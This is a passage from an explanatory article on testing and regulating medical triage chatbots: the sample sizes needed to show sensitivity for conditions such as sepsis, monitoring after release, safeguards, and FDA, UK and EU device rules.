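Finally, the test needs to include ordinary cases, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital. If a chatbot raised false alarms for 10% of 1,000 consecutive ordinary patients, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 12%, which is precise enough to compare tools.

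### How many cases does each condition need?

Suppose a chatbot's true sensitivity for sepsis is 95%. The chance that it gets *n* different patients with sepsis right in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. Getting all 59 right is therefore good evidence that its sensitivity is above 95%. This is the same calculation as for the 100 Boston conversations, except that every case here is an emergency.

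One miss doesn't have to mean failure, provided there are more cases. With one miss allowed, the condition becomes:

*0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ < 0.05*

The smallest *n* that satisfies this condition is 93. The table gives the number of patients needed to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above a given level.

| Misses allowed | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
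| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good chatbot can fail them by chance. One with a true sensitivity of 99% would get through 59 patients without a miss only 55% of the time. It would pass the 93-patient version 76% of the time and the 124-patient version 87% of the time. If it had to get through 59 patients without a miss for each of ten conditions, it would pass all ten less than 1% of the time. A developer confident in a product should therefore want a bigger test.

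Researchers must choose the number of patients in advance. If they planned for 59, saw one miss and then extended the test to 93, a chatbot with 95% sensitivity would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of less than 5%.

Typical and sparse cases need to be counted separately. If 50 of 59 sepsis patients were obvious cases, catching all 59 would be weak evidence that a chatbot can recognise the less obvious ones. Testing ten conditions with 59 typical and 59 sparse patients each would take 1,180 patients. That is a lot of work, but a trial would need 100,000 or more patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

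The pass mark is a judgement. Clinicians miss roughly 10% of sepsis cases, so a 99% requirement would hold chatbots to a much higher standard than doctors. A lower mark might be reasonable if volunteers using the chatbot also did clearly better than those using a web search. Whatever the mark, researchers should publish the number of misses and a confidence interval for each condition, so that people who disagree with the mark can apply their own.

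### Why rewording a case doesn't add a patient

Multiplying 0.95 by itself 59 times is valid only if the cases are independent, and rewordings of one vignette aren't.

A chatbot that misses one patient in five has about a 1 in 500,000 chance (0.8⁵⁹) of correctly judging 59 messages that each describe a different patient. If the 59 messages instead describe only four patients in different words, and the chatbot treats every version of a patient the same way, its chance of a perfect score is 41% (0.8⁴).

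Having several volunteers describe the same patient to a chatbot doesn't increase the number of patients in a study, but it is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on what people choose to mention.

### Repeating the test after every update

The ChatGPT Health study covered one version of a product over three days. Mount Sinai itself says performance may change as the models do. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and had no part in the study, said "independent evaluation should be routine, not optional".

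Companies give chatbots hidden instructions, and changing those can change the advice, as a new model can. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgently someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave acceptable advice for 90.0% of the vignettes. Without the instruction, it had scored 74.2% on the same messages when it answered in prose and 86.7% when it gave a single letter. The 90.0% comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a change of even a few points is a reason to test again.

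Repeating all three parts every few weeks would be impractical. A developer could run the scripted conversations on every update and bring back the volunteers when the scripted results change or a new generation of model is released. Comparing two versions on the same patients makes it easier to detect a decline. For example, suppose the new version misses eight patients whom the old one got right and catches only one whom the old one missed. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

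Someone other than the developer should hold the test cases and keep them private, because developers who see the same cases repeatedly can tune a chatbot to pass them. Some of the cases would have to be new each year.

### Finding missed emergencies after release

Even a good test will leave out some conditions and some kinds of user, so companies also need to look for cases the chatbot missed among their users. A chatbot that told someone to stay at home could message them a day later, and again after a week, to ask how they are and whether they saw a doctor.

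The hard part is finding out what happened to users who don't reply to follow-up. A user who never returns may have recovered, gone to hospital, switched to another chatbot or died, and the company's logs look the same in each case. User ratings don't fill this gap, because someone with early sepsis may well give a reassuring answer a thumbs-up before getting worse.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tells 10,000 people to wait, 6,000 of them answer a follow-up message, and two report an emergency. That suggests about three missed emergencies per 10,000 people. But if ten of the 4,000 who didn't reply were in intensive care or had died, the true figure would be 12. Phoning a random 400 of those who didn't reply wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because on average only one of them would have had an emergency.

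Hospital and death records can cover people who never reply to follow-up surveys. With users' consent, researchers could link chats to those records and look for anyone who became dangerously ill within a few days. Suppose a million people with symptoms of infection agreed, and 1 in 5,000 of them, or 200 people, developed sepsis. If the chatbot had told 20 of those 200 to stay at home, its miss rate would be 10%, with a confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. No study of a chatbot has measured the miss rate for sepsis nearly that precisely.

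Linked records have problems of their own:

- People who consent may differ from those who don't, and the sickest may never have been well enough to answer the question.
- The link has to include people whom the chatbot sent to hospital, or there is no total to divide the misses by.
- Good advice can hide its own success. Someone who gets antibiotics early may never develop sepsis, so won't appear among the cases the chatbot caught.
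- Some people had only an ordinary infection when they asked. Doctors who don't know the outcome should read each chat and judge whether the advice was reasonable at the time.

Hospitals could also ask patients with sepsis, or their families, whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it advised. This is cheaper, but it leaves out people who died at home unless coroners ask too.

Incident reports can quickly reveal a new kind of failure, but they can't give a miss rate. Makers of medical devices generally have to report serious incidents, but most general-purpose chatbots aren't sold as devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring AI tools after release are looser than they should be.

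### Do the safeguards work?

#### Fixed red-flag rules

A developer can add ordinary software that looks for danger signs and overrides the model, for example by showing an emergency message whenever a user reports chest pain with breathlessness. Software that can only raise the level of urgency can't directly cause a missed emergency, but it can cause false alarms.

The evidence for such rules is mixed. Symptom checkers, many of them built on rules, recognised only about half of emergencies in the 2020 test. In the hospital triage study by Heerschap and colleagues, an LLM with a set of rules under-triaged more patients than one without. But those rules only guided the model's decision, so the result isn't evidence against rules that override it.

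ChatGPT Health's crisis banner is closer to an override, but according to Mount Sinai, it appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than in cases where people described how they intended to harm themselves.

Override rules also tend to fail on the same cases as the model. If a model misses 10% of emergencies and the rules catch half of those, the miss rate falls to 5%. But the patients the model misses will often be those who never mentioned a danger sign, so they won't trigger a rule. The rules would work better if the chatbot had to ask about danger signs before it could tell anyone to stay at home, which is another reason to let the model lead the interview.

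#### Safety-netting

Safety-netting takes almost no effort, and it is the only safeguard that can help someone whose illness isn't yet recognisable. Chatbots already did something like it in most of the prose answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, and a doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe.

That was one doctor's opinion of the text, and the benefit depends on what people do with it. A patient who becomes confused may not recognise the confusion, and a long list of warnings is easy to forget. No trial appears to have tested whether safety-netting by a chatbot gets people to hospital sooner. The volunteer part of the test could give an early indication if researchers asked people a day later which changes they had been told to watch for.

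#### Handing over to a nurse or doctor

Clinician involvement has the best record of any safeguard, because the studies with no serious harm attributed to the AI all had clinicians involved. But those studies can't show how much the clinicians contributed to that result, and Dutch studies of out-of-hours care found that nurses and doctors miss emergencies too.

If the chatbot triggers the hand-over to a nurse, the nurse will never hear about the patients it wrongly reassured. A service could have nurses read a random sample of the chats in which the chatbot advised waiting. That would catch few missed cases in time to help those patients, but it would show how often the advice was unreasonable.

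Nurses who see the chatbot's conclusion may simply agree with it, a tendency called automation bias. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, says this bias leads people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared, and that it gets worse when a decision is urgent. A nurse should therefore see the patient's answers before the chatbot's recommendation.

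### How a product's stated purpose decides whether it is a medical device

US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Two chatbots could therefore use the same model and give the same answer about chest pain but have different legal status. A chatbot advertised as a way to decide whether you need an ambulance is probably a medical device, while one sold as a general assistant that also answers health questions may not be.

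The guidance on decision support mostly covers software for professionals. Software that supports a doctor's decision can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, including that the doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. Software meant for urgent decisions fails that condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore not count as a device, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does.

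The guidance is formally stricter about software for patients. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But FDA also publishes a list of software that may be a device but that it doesn't intend to regulate actively, because it considers the risk to the public lower. Two items on the list describe symptom checkers almost exactly.

| Software | FDA's position |
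|---|---|
| Suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor, who can check the reasoning | Generally not regulated as a device |
| Alerts a doctor to possible sepsis or stroke | Regulated as a device |
| Gives recommendations to patients or caregivers | Meets the definition of a device |
| Uses a symptom checklist to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional | May be a device, but rules not enforced |
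| Uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility | May be a device, but rules not enforced |

Oddly, this means a sepsis alert for a hospital doctor, who can examine the patient, has to meet the rules for devices, while a questionnaire that tells someone at home whether to go to hospital may not have to. It isn't clear whether an open-ended chat counts as a "questionnaire", and the list dates from before chatbots became popular.

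A company might instead call its product a wellness tool. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) exempts low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep and fitness trackers. The agency doesn't intend to check whether these products meet the rules for devices, including the duty to report incidents. It also says that coverage under the policy isn't evidence that a product is safe or effective. How the agency treats a low-risk product depends on the product's intended use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

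The wellness policy is poorly suited to triage. For products that estimate readings such as blood pressure, the guidance allows a message that seeing a professional may help, but not one that names a disease or recommends a specific clinical action. Whether a product qualifies depends on its interface and functions as well as its advertising. By that standard, a chatbot that tells a user "this could be sepsis, go to hospital now" is not a wellness product, even if it is labelled as one.

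### What companies say their products are for

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it said the product was designed to support medical care, not replace it, and wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said that doctors had helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to follow up with a clinician. Anthropic describes the health features of its chatbot, Claude, as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments, and says that Claude directs people to professionals for personal guidance.

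These descriptions are probably sincere, and they match much of what people do with chatbots. But KFF's poll found that people also use AI to help decide whether to seek care, and ChatGPT Health answered when researchers asked it to choose between staying at home and going to the emergency department. A disclaimer may change a product's legal status without changing how frightened people use it.

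MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's authority. The agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so most firms were staying in areas that don't trigger device rules.

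### What may change in the US

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change any policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it, including some on assessing a model's competence before release and monitoring it afterwards.

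The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. A chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital would score high on the second scale even if it only gives advice. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

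### The UK and the EU

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses intended purpose to decide whether a product is a medical device, and judges that purpose from the product's labels, instructions and advertising. In 2023, it said that general-purpose LLMs were unlikely to count as medical devices if their developers made no medical claims for them, but that models developed or adapted for medical purposes probably would. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, but those duties don't apply to chatbots that aren't medical devices.

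EU law defines intended purpose similarly, but its rules for software are stricter once a product counts as a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A chatbot sold for recognising emergencies could plausibly be class III.

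The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classifies AI in devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk, along with systems for triaging emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show adequate accuracy. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for devices, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. None of these laws sets a minimum sensitivity for sepsis or any other emergency.

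### Release first or test first?

Developers have a serious case for wide access, because people often have questions when clinics are shut, and many can't afford a doctor or live far from one. A chatbot should be compared with what they would do otherwise, which may be a web search or nothing. In the NOHARM benchmark, even the worst model's advice was less likely to cause severe harm than doing nothing. If a chatbot is better than the alternative, every month of testing before release also does harm, and nobody counts the people who would have gone to hospital in time had they been able to use it.

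In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It accepts that rules can be too strict or too lax, and it supports judging a tool partly by the consequences of an incorrect output.

The argument for testing chatbots first is that their mistakes can harm many people and the harm is hard to see. A doctor who wrongly reassures patients with early sepsis affects one practice, but a chatbot that makes the same mistake can repeat it with thousands of people before anyone notices. Most of NOHARM's cases were not urgent, so its results don't show that a chatbot is better than nothing in an emergency. If someone would have gone to hospital without asking a chatbot, false reassurance can only harm them.

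The two sides also disagree about who should test the chatbots. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is a reasonable argument for having companies pay for the tests and fix the faults, but a weaker one for letting them judge their own tools, since they choose which results to publish.

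The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if a product is closely monitored afterwards. That would be sensible for many products, but it depends on the monitoring being able to detect harm. For a triage chatbot, this means the company must be able to find out what happened to the people the chatbot told to stay at home. Any such arrangement for triage should therefore require chats to be linked to hospital records from release.

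The scripted conversations take days rather than years, which also makes the choice less stark. A company could run them before release, publish the misses for each condition, and let the chatbot answer general health questions in the meantime. Until the chatbot had passed for a given condition, it could tell people to seek care, but it wouldn't tell anyone whose symptoms might fit that condition that waiting was safe. This would send more people to doctors unnecessarily, which gives the company a good reason to finish the tests.
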